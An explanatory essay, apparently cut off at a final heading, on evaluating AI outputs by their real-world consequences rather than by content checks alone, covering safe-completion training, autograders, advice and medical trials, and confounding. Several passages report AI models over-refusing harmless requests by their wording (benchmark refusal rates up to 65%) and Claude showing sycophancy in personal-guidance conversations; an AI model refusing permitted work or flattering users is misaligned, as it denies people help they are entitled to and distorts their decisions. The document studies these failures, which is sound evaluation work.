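# Evaluating AI outputs by their downstream consequences

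## Judging what an output says and judging what it does

Safety evaluation of artificial intelligence tests whether an AI system harms people or could harm them. In most safety evaluations, an evaluator reads the system's outputs and checks each one against a written rule. An output is whatever the system produces in one step, such as an answer, a ranked feed, or an action like sending an email. An answer that contains instructions for a weapon, for example, would fail. This kind of judgement is a content check, whether a person or a language model makes it. A language model that scores text against a rubric is an autograder. Developers now rely heavily on autograders because they can score thousands of outputs in the time a person needs for a few.

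Consequence evaluation measures what a system's output caused by comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under some stated alternative. The outcome it measures is a later state of a person or of the world, such as health, a decision or time spent. Doctors evaluate drugs this way, as advertisers do campaigns. AI developers evaluate outputs this way much less often, partly because a content check can run before anyone has seen the output, while an outcome exists only after somebody has received the output and done something with it.

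### Intent, content and outcome

A safety judgement can also consider a third thing, the apparent intent of the person asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, separates all three with an example. The company's o3 model received two requests for the same electrical details of a circuit that ignites a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One read like a dry engineering problem, while the other opened by asking how to light the charge from far away. The model answered the first in full and refused the second.

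Judging intent means trying to work out whether the person asking is setting up a fireworks display or building a bomb. Judging content means checking whether the answer contains figures that would let anybody build the circuit. Judging the outcome means finding out what the people who received the answer went on to do, and whether it led to any injury that would not have happened if they had only had the manufacturer's data sheet. The three judgements can disagree, since a malicious user may get a useless answer and a well-meaning user may cause serious harm by acting on an unobjectionable one.

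### How a content check works now

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge the user's intent. Under this method, called refusal training, the model either complied fully or refused, depending on how harmful the request looked. This works for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use ones, where the same information serves legitimate and harmful ends. A user can disguise a harmful purpose, and a cautious model will turn away the honest majority. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved to a method called safe-completions, which judges the output instead.

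Training has two stages. In the first, the model studies worked examples and learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, the model writes answers of its own and receives a numerical reward for each. Two scoring models read the request and the final answer. One gives a safety score from 0 (a severe or definite breach of the written policy for that topic) to 1 (full compliance), with borderline breaches in between. The other gives a helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1, and counts indirect help, such as a safer alternative, as well as direct help. Then:

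reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, so an output needs both to be high. For illustration, suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which makes its reward 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and offers a checklist of questions for a licensed supplier might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful response the policy allows.

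OpenAI rewrote the policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The old test was whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the response would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action. The new rule allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not a targeted procedure. Intent still matters in one respect, since a user who announces a wish to blow up a building gets a refusal even for information the policy otherwise allows.

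"Lowering the barrier" is a claim about consequences, but the grader judges it by reading the answer. The results Yuan and colleagues report also rest on reading. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four answers to each. GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because those two models differ in many ways, the team also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method, one with safe completion and the other with refusal training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and roughly as safe on the rest. Human reviewers who never saw OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

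The team also graded how bad the failures were. Among unsafe answers on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's fell into the moderate or high harm categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The grader was instructed to reason about how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its grade is a forecast made from the conversation alone, which may be accurate, but nobody checked whether any harm followed.

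Other work that uses the language of outcomes also relies on predicting them. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) separate "semantic risk", which lies in the wording of a request, from "outcome risk", which is the danger of fulfilling it. Their standard example is how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), which models often refuse to answer because of the verb. They built 600 test requests in which the two risks sometimes match and sometimes conflict. All twelve models they tested refused some harmless requests and answered some harmful ones. Separating the two risks improves on matching keywords, but outcome risk here is still a yes-or-no label that the researchers fixed when they wrote each question, without observing any consequences.

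By late 2026, content checks covered actions as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure. This is the share of cases in which policy does not disallow the model's response and actions. Judgement of the user has also partly returned. OpenAI tests whether the model can detect harmful intent that emerges only across a whole conversation, and it has trained the model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

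Content checks have also become better at finding faults in the training methods that use them. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one task in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, and counts a model as safe on a set only if all three of its answers are safe. Models with similar average safety scored differently on this stricter measure. High-level answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe surprisingly often, since an abstract account can still reveal a weak point, while answers that first recast the request as a safer task did much better. This casts doubt on the middle option in safe-completion training, which is to give a high-level answer, although the safety judgments again came from an autograder.

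### Three layers of evaluation

The complaint that safety testing stops at the output dates back to at least 2023. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorted evaluations into three layers by what they examine. Capability evaluation examines the system and its outputs, human interaction evaluation examines people using the system, and systemic impact evaluation examines the wider structures around it, such as the economy, public institutions and the natural environment.

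The paper uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can show how often a model states falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on the reader, the setting and whether the product labels its content as synthetic. Whether they harm public knowledge also depends on things like fact-checkers and trusted sources. The paper concedes that testing at the capability layer "does not assess downstream harm per se", though it can indicate where harm is likely. The summary *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that, of the existing evaluations the group surveyed, 85.6% were in the capability layer, 9.1% concerned human interaction and 5.3% concerned systemic impact. Those figures are three years old and describe published work, so they are at best a rough guide to what companies do in private.

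The layers do not exactly match the distinction between content and consequence. A study of nurses using a diagnostic tool belongs to the human interaction layer, but without a comparison it cannot show what the tool changed. An evaluation of consequences has to involve people and compare what happens with an alternative.

### An assistant that gives advice

Suppose an AI assistant has 10 million users, and 1 million of them ask it for advice on a major decision, such as whether to leave a job, end a marriage or move abroad. The provider is considering a new version, and the outcome of interest is whether the person regrets the decision within a year. Under the old version, 2.0% of those who ask for advice regret their decision, which is 20,000 people. Each change of 0.1 percentage points in that rate means 1,000 more or fewer people with regrets.

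Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, examined a random sample of 1 million conversations and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then built training material around the situations that provoked sycophancy, and the next model showed half the rate on relationship questions. This kind of content checking is useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead, or how they acted afterwards. It is also risky to infer these effects from the advice itself. In the randomised experiment of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI whose advice favoured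 people's initial leanings still drew the choices of opposed groups closer together.

A provider could look for regret in the transcripts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, does something close to this. Its grader looks for users who regret an action, and marks a case only if the user ties the action to the AI. For example, it counts a user who writes that the assistant's email backfired, but not one who only mentions making a terrible decision last week. The rule is sensibly strict, but it can identify only users who come back and report their regret. Even those reports don't show what would have happened without the AI, since the email a user would have written alone might have been received worse.

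### The two judgements in symbols

Let x be a request and y the output the system gives in reply. A content check is a function

h(x, y)

that returns a label, for instance 1 for "unacceptable" and 0 for "acceptable". Its inputs are the request and the output, so the provider can compute it for the new version's advice before a single user has read any.

A consequence evaluation estimates

E[U | do(y)] − E[U | do(y′)]

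U is the outcome. In the advice case, U is 1 if a person regrets the decision within a year and 0 otherwise. E is the average over a stated group of people, so E[U] is the share who regret the decision. The symbol y′ (read "y prime") is the alternative to y, such as the old version's answer, a search engine, or no answer. Changing y′ changes the result. The vertical bar means "given", and do(y) means that someone sets the output to y from outside, regardless of who is asking. The whole difference is the effect of y. Since U counts regrets, a negative effect is an improvement.

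The provider wants to compare versions more than single sentences, so y can stand for the new version and y′ for the old one. The right-hand term is then 0.020. If the left-hand term is 0.019, the effect is −0.001, or 1,000 fewer regretted decisions among the million.

Each person has two potential outcomes, one under y and one under y′, and nobody ever observes both. An evaluator can average over groups instead, but *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) explains that questions about what would have happened to a particular individual are much harder to answer than questions about the average. An average effect of zero might mean that the new version changed nobody's outcome, but it might equally mean that the new version prevented a regret for 5,000 people and caused one for 5,000 others.

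### Why a correlation is not the effect

The provider generally can't replace the experiment by using its existing logs to compare people who received different kinds of answers. The logs supply E[U | y], the expected outcome among people who happened to receive output y. As Imbens explains, this differs from E[U | do(y)], the expected outcome if someone set the output to y.

Suppose the old version adds a warning to some of its advice, mostly when a plan looks risky, and the warnings have no effect. People regret risky plans 6% of the time and ordinary plans 1% of the time, whether or not they were warned.

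| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Risky plans | 9,000 regrets among 150,000 people (6%) | 3,000 among 50,000 (6%) |
| Ordinary plans | 500 among 50,000 (1%) | 7,500 among 750,000 (1%) |
| Everyone | 9,500 among 200,000 (4.75%) | 10,500 among 800,000 (1.3%) |

Overall, warned users regret their decisions more than three times as often as unwarned users, even though the warnings have no effect. The riskiness of the plan is a confounder because it influences both which answer a person gets and how things turn out. A careless analyst who overlooked this would conclude that warnings do harm. Even if the warnings had cut regret in half, the warned group would still have looked worse, at about 2.4% against 1.3%.

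Comparing the versions within each row gives the right answer here, but only because the table records how risky each plan was. A provider's logs may include a rough measure of risk, but they will omit much else that matters, such as whether the user has savings or a supportive spouse. Adjusting for recorded facts can't be relied on to remove the influence of an unrecorded confounder. Assigning versions at random avoids this problem because the assignment doesn't depend on users' plans or circumstances.

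The effect of a single feature of a text is also hard to isolate. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that a passage mixes the feature under study with other information, which significantly biases naive estimates of the feature's effect. For example, answers with warnings may also be longer or say more about money. Randomly assigning whole versions can show the provider that the new version lowers regret, but to attribute that effect to the warnings, the provider would have to separate them from everything else that changed in the text.

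## When a content check is enough and when it misleads

Anyone planning a safety evaluation has to decide first whether reading the outputs is enough. It is if acceptable text reliably leads to acceptable results and alarming text to bad ones. But acceptable text can also lead to bad results, and alarming text to acceptable ones, so there are four cases to consider.

| | Effect not harmful | Effect harmful |
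|---|---|---|
| Content acceptable | Sensible advice that helps, or changes nothing | Correct advice that the reader misunderstands, or that suits most people and injures a few |
| Content alarming | A blunt answer about how to "kill" a computer process | Working instructions for a weapon that somebody uses |

A content check is enough when it passes sensible advice and blocks weapon instructions. It fails when it passes acceptable-looking text that does damage, or blocks alarming text that would have done none. Harm is measured against the stated alternative, so dangerous-looking instructions may do no additional harm if any search engine supplies them in the same detail.

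### When people follow an AI's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that checked every message and also followed up the people who received them. The team, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, people spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The eight covered every combination of whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the model had the person's details. In the ninth, the control, people talked to the same model about a hobby. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

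To protect participants, the team trained a small language model to filter out harmful messages, using thousands of example answers that medical, careers and relationship professionals had graded for harm. This autograder checked each message before the participant saw it, and if it flagged one as harmful, the system discarded the message and generated another. Researchers later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged about 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one such message. Instructions that stressed safety made no detectable difference to the rate.

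The content of the advice was very safe. At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice conditions said they had followed the advice they received, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% followed the advice. Yet it brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, but this difference had disappeared by follow-up. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, roughly 6–8% of people in each condition got noticeably worse, with no clear difference between conditions.

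This is good evidence that one short, filtered conversation with GPT-4o has little effect on the average well-being of the general public. It is not evidence about the harmful messages, because nobody received them. It also doesn't show whether the career advice helped anyone's career, since the team measured how people felt. The comparison was another conversation with the same chatbot, so any effect common to all chatbot conversations would cancel out. The study left out people in crisis and people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day, the groups in the most serious allegations of harm.

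The study could also have missed rare harms, because only about 240 people in the control group completed the follow-up. By a rough calculation, the share of people who deteriorated could have been three percentage points higher in the group that received advice, and the difference would still have been indistinguishable from chance. Among the million advice-seekers in the earlier example, that would be 30,000 more people who deteriorated.

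### Correct answers that did not help

Medical questions offer a clearer case of good content with a poor result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten scenarios written by doctors. For each, the models had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%.

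The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through the same scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. People using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

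The transcripts show where information was lost between users and models. Users left out symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models' replies included a relevant condition in about 66–73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The replies typically offered about two possibilities, of which only about a third were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking among them. Small differences in phrasing could also change the advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

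Simpler tests did not predict these results. The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions that matched the scenarios were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. The team also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

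The study has two limits. Its participants imagined being ill, so it measured their decisions rather than their health, and its models date from 2024. Newer models do well on some text-only tests. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots recognised emergencies well and tended to err by advising more urgent care than necessary. But a language model wrote the patients' messages in that test, and Bean and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such messages are a good substitute for those of real patients.

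The gap also depends on the user. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, who reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. Medical students presumably know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to discard. The same model can therefore help one group a great deal and another not at all, and grading its answers cannot reveal this difference.

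Reading the records of real consultations can mislead in a similar way. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, who wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement when they judged the plans without knowing which was which. The notes omit any symptom the health worker missed, so someone who only reads them can't take it into account. The health workers themselves were highly satisfied with the model's comments, which is a reason for caution about using user ratings as a training signal.

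A larger trial in Kenya also measured patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI assistant. Expert reviewers rated the assisted officers' treatment plans more highly. But within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the higher-rated plans may have helped patients a little or not at all.

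### Accurate predictions that make things worse

Accuracy can mislead as a test once people act on the output, even though it seems safer than a rubric because the evaluator compares the output with what happened. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts, from how fast a tumour is growing, whether the patient will be alive in six months. It then treats only the patients who are predicted to survive, reasoning that they have enough time left to justify the side effects. But fast-growing tumours, which shorten life, also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

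To use invented numbers, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, for which radiotherapy does not affect survival, and 100 have fast-growing ones.

| Tumour | Model's forecast of survival | Alive at six months when the hospital treats everyone | Alive when it treats only good forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
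| All patients | | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 |

The forecasts matched the hospital's records perfectly, and acting on them caused 20 deaths. Yet the model now looks better on a standard measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the change of policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

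Calibration, which compares each forecast with the share of patients who survive, would have revealed the problem in this case, since the model forecast 40% survival and only 20% lived. But good calibration doesn't show that a model has helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed outcomes for any group, because a change in a group's survival would make the old forecast for that group wrong. A useful model therefore makes some of its own forecasts wrong. For example, when doctors give preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer heart attacks follow than the model predicted. Someone who monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

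These results come from theory and simulations that assume a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they do not show how common the problem is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the problem could arise with a rule that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. Survival among those patients might then fall, and if the treatment later improved, the hospital would have no way to tell. An accuracy score uses real outcomes but doesn't show what would have happened without the model. To estimate that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some caregivers at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

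### Alarming text that does no harm

The opposite mistake is to stop an output that would have hurt nobody. CB-Bench, a set of 600 test requests from Wu and colleagues, measures both mistakes. Each request joins a background sentence that sounds alarming or innocent to a question that is harmful or harmless to answer. The requests form 150 sets of four, with one request for each combination, on topics including gene editing, credit cards and lockpicking. The results below, published in October 2025 and rounded here, show how often the twelve openly available models tested went wrong when the wording didn't match the risk.

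| Model | Answered a harmful question in innocent wording | Refused a harmless question in alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 17% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78% | 5% |
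| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 65% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% |

No model did well on both the harmful and the harmless questions. Those that rarely refused harmless questions answered most of the harmful ones, and the cautious models refused between 38% and 65% of the harmless ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason step by step makes its results worse, mainly because it refuses more. The two versions of Qwen3 fit that conclusion, but the DeepSeek and QwQ models also reason step by step, and they refused less than any of the others. All twelve models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

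The grades, like the risk labels, are predictions made from text. GPT-4o drafted the requests, the researchers filtered them by hand, and GPT-4o then graded the answers for compliance, harmfulness and helpfulness. On a sample of 100 answers, its grades agreed well with those of three human annotators, so they reflect which answers look dangerous to people. They don't measure whether the answers would enable anybody to do something dangerous. Laboratory uplift trials address that question by comparing people who have AI access with people who don't.

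Safeguards in real products can also respond to the wrong thing. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that researchers testing a consumer health service found that its crisis warning appeared for a user who had not thought through a plan for suicide, but not for one who mentioned a specific method.

Bad advice from an AI may do no harm if a clinician decides whether to act on it. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with the AI's most serious alerts and rated 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the AI's advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 cases, and independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But the clinicians' independence also had a drawback. Most of the advice was good, and the experts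 thought the decision to follow or ignore it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

### The case for content checks

The best reason to check content is that it can prevent harm. The filter in the UK advice trial replaced harmful messages before participants saw them, while a consequence evaluation could only have measured the harm afterward. But the check must be accurate, which is difficult when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a checker is right 96% of the time on safe and harmful messages alike, and 90 messages in every 100,000 are harmful. It catches about 86 of the 90, but it also flags about 4,000 safe ones. Those false flags hardly matter if the system just writes another answer, but they are a serious problem if each one suspends someone's account. The trial's filter scored 96% on test examples, after the team had removed those that experts disagreed about, and it flagged few messages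 in practice. The researchers reviewed only flagged messages by hand, so their figure of 0.09% for harmful messages excludes any that the filter missed.

Content checks also take less time and fewer resources than measuring outcomes. The UK team's filter was a small model that could read messages as fast as GPT-4o wrote them. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients over almost three months and still could not settle whether the assistant helped. Treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, one of the trial's authors told NPR (2026). The savings are smaller when a check depends on expert judgement. Luettgau and colleagues collected at least two expert ratings of each training example, but the experts agreed only weakly, so a model trained on their ratings would not settle the disagreement. Agreement ranged from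 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A trial reports an average, which can hide serious errors, while a content check can examine every output. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 736 paired decisions by 46 physicians, who did not know that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model's help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have. An average gain does not justify letting wrong answers through, and checking each answer might catch them.

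Even when every output is checked, the ratings can mislead if the grader has no information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for users with detailed profiles. For example, a plan for getting in shape for a big event suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. When the grader was given the profiles of highly vulnerable users, the typical rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers did not validate the grader against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that grading each answer against several kinds of user would be an inexpensive improvement.

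Another argument for content checks is that they need no experiments on people. No ethics committee would let researchers give people dangerous medical advice to study its effects. In the Nigerian study, physicians examined and treated every patient separately so that the AI could not affect anyone's care. But a company that releases a product after checking only its content also exposes people to unknown effects, and without a comparison group it may never find out what they were. After researchers tested ChatGPT Health's emergency advice, John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health, said that a product like this needs a controlled trial before its release (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026). OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions, but if that is correct, it is a reason to test the chatbot with people who can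 ask them.

Finally, some outputs are wrong regardless of their consequences. An assistant that reveals a patient's medical record to a stranger has done wrong even if the stranger immediately forgets it. So has one that invents a court case or lies to its user about what it has done. A content check is the right way to evaluate these outputs because no outcome would excuse them. But this argument doesn't apply to every rule. Evidence about effects could show, for example, that OpenAI's "meaningful facilitation" rule is too strict or too lax.

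### Choosing a check, a consequence evaluation or both

A content check is enough for outputs that are wrong in themselves. Evaluators also have to rely on one when the harm would be severe, irreversible and immediate, such as from working instructions for a weapon or an AI agent's command to delete a hospital's records, because measuring the harm would mean allowing it. For low-stakes outputs that reach few people, a study of effects is rarely worth doing. A content check may also be enough when earlier studies of similar users have shown that its score predicts the outcome well enough to be used in its place.

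A content check can reveal little about some outputs, such as a single risk score or a ranked feed. These may contain nothing objectionable, and any harm they do comes from how people respond to them. A consequence evaluation is most needed in these cases, and also when the disputed claim is about effects, for example that a tool improves patients' health. High ratings for the tool's text can't establish that claim, as the Kenyan trial found.

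A content check and a trial are both necessary when the text could be dangerous in itself and its effects also depend on how people interpret it or act on it. Most products that give advice are like this. The check should come first and stay on during the trial, as it did in the UK study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a similar sequence at Penda Health, the company that runs the Kenyan clinics. Before the randomised trial, during the early use of its assistant, Penda audited 100 randomly selected cases by comparing the notes before and after the AI's response.

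Before paying for a consequence evaluation, the evaluator should ask what result would change the decision and whether an affordable study could detect it. If the provider would release the product whatever the result, the study wastes participants' time. If the outcome is too rare to measure, the evaluator should rely on the content check and report the effect as unknown rather than absent.

The provider of the advice assistant should run both a content check and a comparison of what happens to people who use each version. The content check can stop the new version from recommending something dangerous or flattering a user into a bad decision, but only the comparison can detect a small fall in regretted decisions.

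## Choosing the outcome, the people affected and the time horizon

In the running example, the provider of the advice assistant measures users' regret within a year. It could have chosen a different outcome, group of people or time horizon. A user who ends a marriage may never regret it while the former spouse suffers for years, and someone who resigns may be miserable in the second month and glad by the twelfth. The provider has to make these choices before collecting data, because a study can only reveal effects on the people and outcomes it covers.

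Environmental regulators have long experience of this problem. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates to 1970 (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*), requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as licensing a railway, before they act. Such a study, called an environmental impact assessment, begins with screening, scoping, describing the baseline and judging significance. All four steps also apply to AI.

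### From screening to significance

In screening, an agency decides how much study a proposal needs. The American test is whether the proposal has a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect", according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. If it does, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement, which covers the alternatives as well as the proposal. If the agency expects no significant effect, or can't tell, it can generally write a shorter assessment.

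The advice provider could screen its own changes this way. It wouldn't need to study a redrawn menu icon, but it would need to study a new version that will advise a million people on major decisions, since even a slight change in its advice could alter thousands of lives. For a change that only makes answers shorter, the provider might run a small study of whether users act differently, and a full one if they do.

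Scoping means listing the effects a proposal might have and choosing which to study in depth. For the assistant, the list might include regret, income, health, the burden on a partner and the user's ability to make decisions without help. The provider can't measure all of these well, so it should study an effect if it could plausibly be large and if finding it would change the decision about release. The provider should also publish a list of the effects it dropped and its reasons, or readers may assume that it looked for them and found nothing.

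The baseline is what would happen without the project. The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment requires a developer to describe the current state of the environment and outline how it would probably change if the project did not go ahead. Forgetting the second part can make a helpful change look harmful. Suppose a recession begins just as the new assistant is released. Regret would have risen from 2.0% to 2.3% under the old version, but it rises only to 2.2% under the new one. Compared with last year's 2.0%, the new version appears to have caused 2,000 extra regrets among the million advice-seekers, but it actually prevented 1,000.

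An effect's significance is how much it matters. The EU directive's criteria for significance include the effect's size, probability, duration and reversibility, and the number of people exposed to it. A provider might fill in a table like this one, in which the ratings are only illustrative.

| Possible effect | Size for each person | Likelihood | Duration | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
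| Leaving a job too soon | Large | Low | Months | Partial, since the old job has usually gone |
| Ending a marriage that could have recovered | Very large | Very low | Years | Rare |
| Moving abroad and coming back | Moderate | Low | Months | Usually possible, at a cost |
| Losing the habit of deciding alone | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps years | Unknown |

If the columns were multiplied into a single score, the result would depend heavily on how many points the assessor gave to an irreversible loss. The same difficulty affects the choice of outcome. If the new version led to 1,400 fewer regretted resignations and 400 more regretted divorces, the total number of regretted decisions would fall by 1,000 and the release would look like a success. A provider that considers divorce more serious should count it separately, and decide to do so before seeing the results.

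### Drawing the causal chain

An AI output usually affects the world through a person, who comes to believe something and then acts on it. An assessor can diagram these steps and note beside each one what evidence would show that it happened.

| Link | In the advice example | Possible measurement | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The assistant tells a user that her savings are enough to resign on | Reading the answer | At once |
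| Belief | She becomes more confident that she can manage without a salary | Questions before and after | The same day |
| Decision | She resigns | A follow-up survey | Weeks later |
| Outcome | She regrets it, or earns less | A second survey | After a year |
| Wider spread | Her partner works longer hours, and a colleague follows her example | Surveys of people who never used the assistant | After a year or more |

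The early links are much easier to measure, partly because effects usually shrink as they pass along the chain. Suppose the new version changes what 10% of advice-seekers believe about their plans, a fifth of those people decide differently as a result, and one in 20 of the changed decisions spares somebody a regret. Then

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

which is the 1,000 fewer regrets per million in the earlier example. If the change in belief took the form of a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who feel confident, a trial with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in regret from 2.0% to 1.9%, the trial would need about 300,000 people in each group.

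But the early links can't show whether the change was good. Whether more confidence helps or hurts someone depends on how sound their plan is. The chain can also break at any point. In the British study of medical questions, it broke between output and belief, and in the Kenyan trial it may have broken between decision and outcome.

It is therefore best to measure at least one early link and one late one. If regret doesn't fall, the early measurement helps to show whether the new version failed to change anyone's mind or changed minds without improving decisions. The assessor should also look for effects that skip a link. For example, a user who talks to the assistant for three hours every night may lose sleep without changing any beliefs.

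### Whose outcome, and after how long

Studies tend to leave out everyone except the user, because the user is the easiest person to survey. If an assistant encourages people to leave their partners, for example, a survey of users misses the partners. The provider could ask participants for permission to contact their partners, but people in the worst relationships would probably refuse, so the partners it reached would not be typical. It could also ask users about effects on their household, which is cheaper but gives only the user's account.

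The time horizon should depend on how long the outcome takes to become clear. Two or three weeks, the follow-up period in the UK advice trial, is long enough to learn whether someone had a difficult conversation with their boss, but too short to learn whether changing career was wise. Over a longer period, participants drop out and the provider may replace the model before the results are in. A reasonable compromise is to survey people at one, six and twelve months, and to name one of these surveys in advance as the main result so that the provider can't later choose whichever looks best.

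### How far downstream to look

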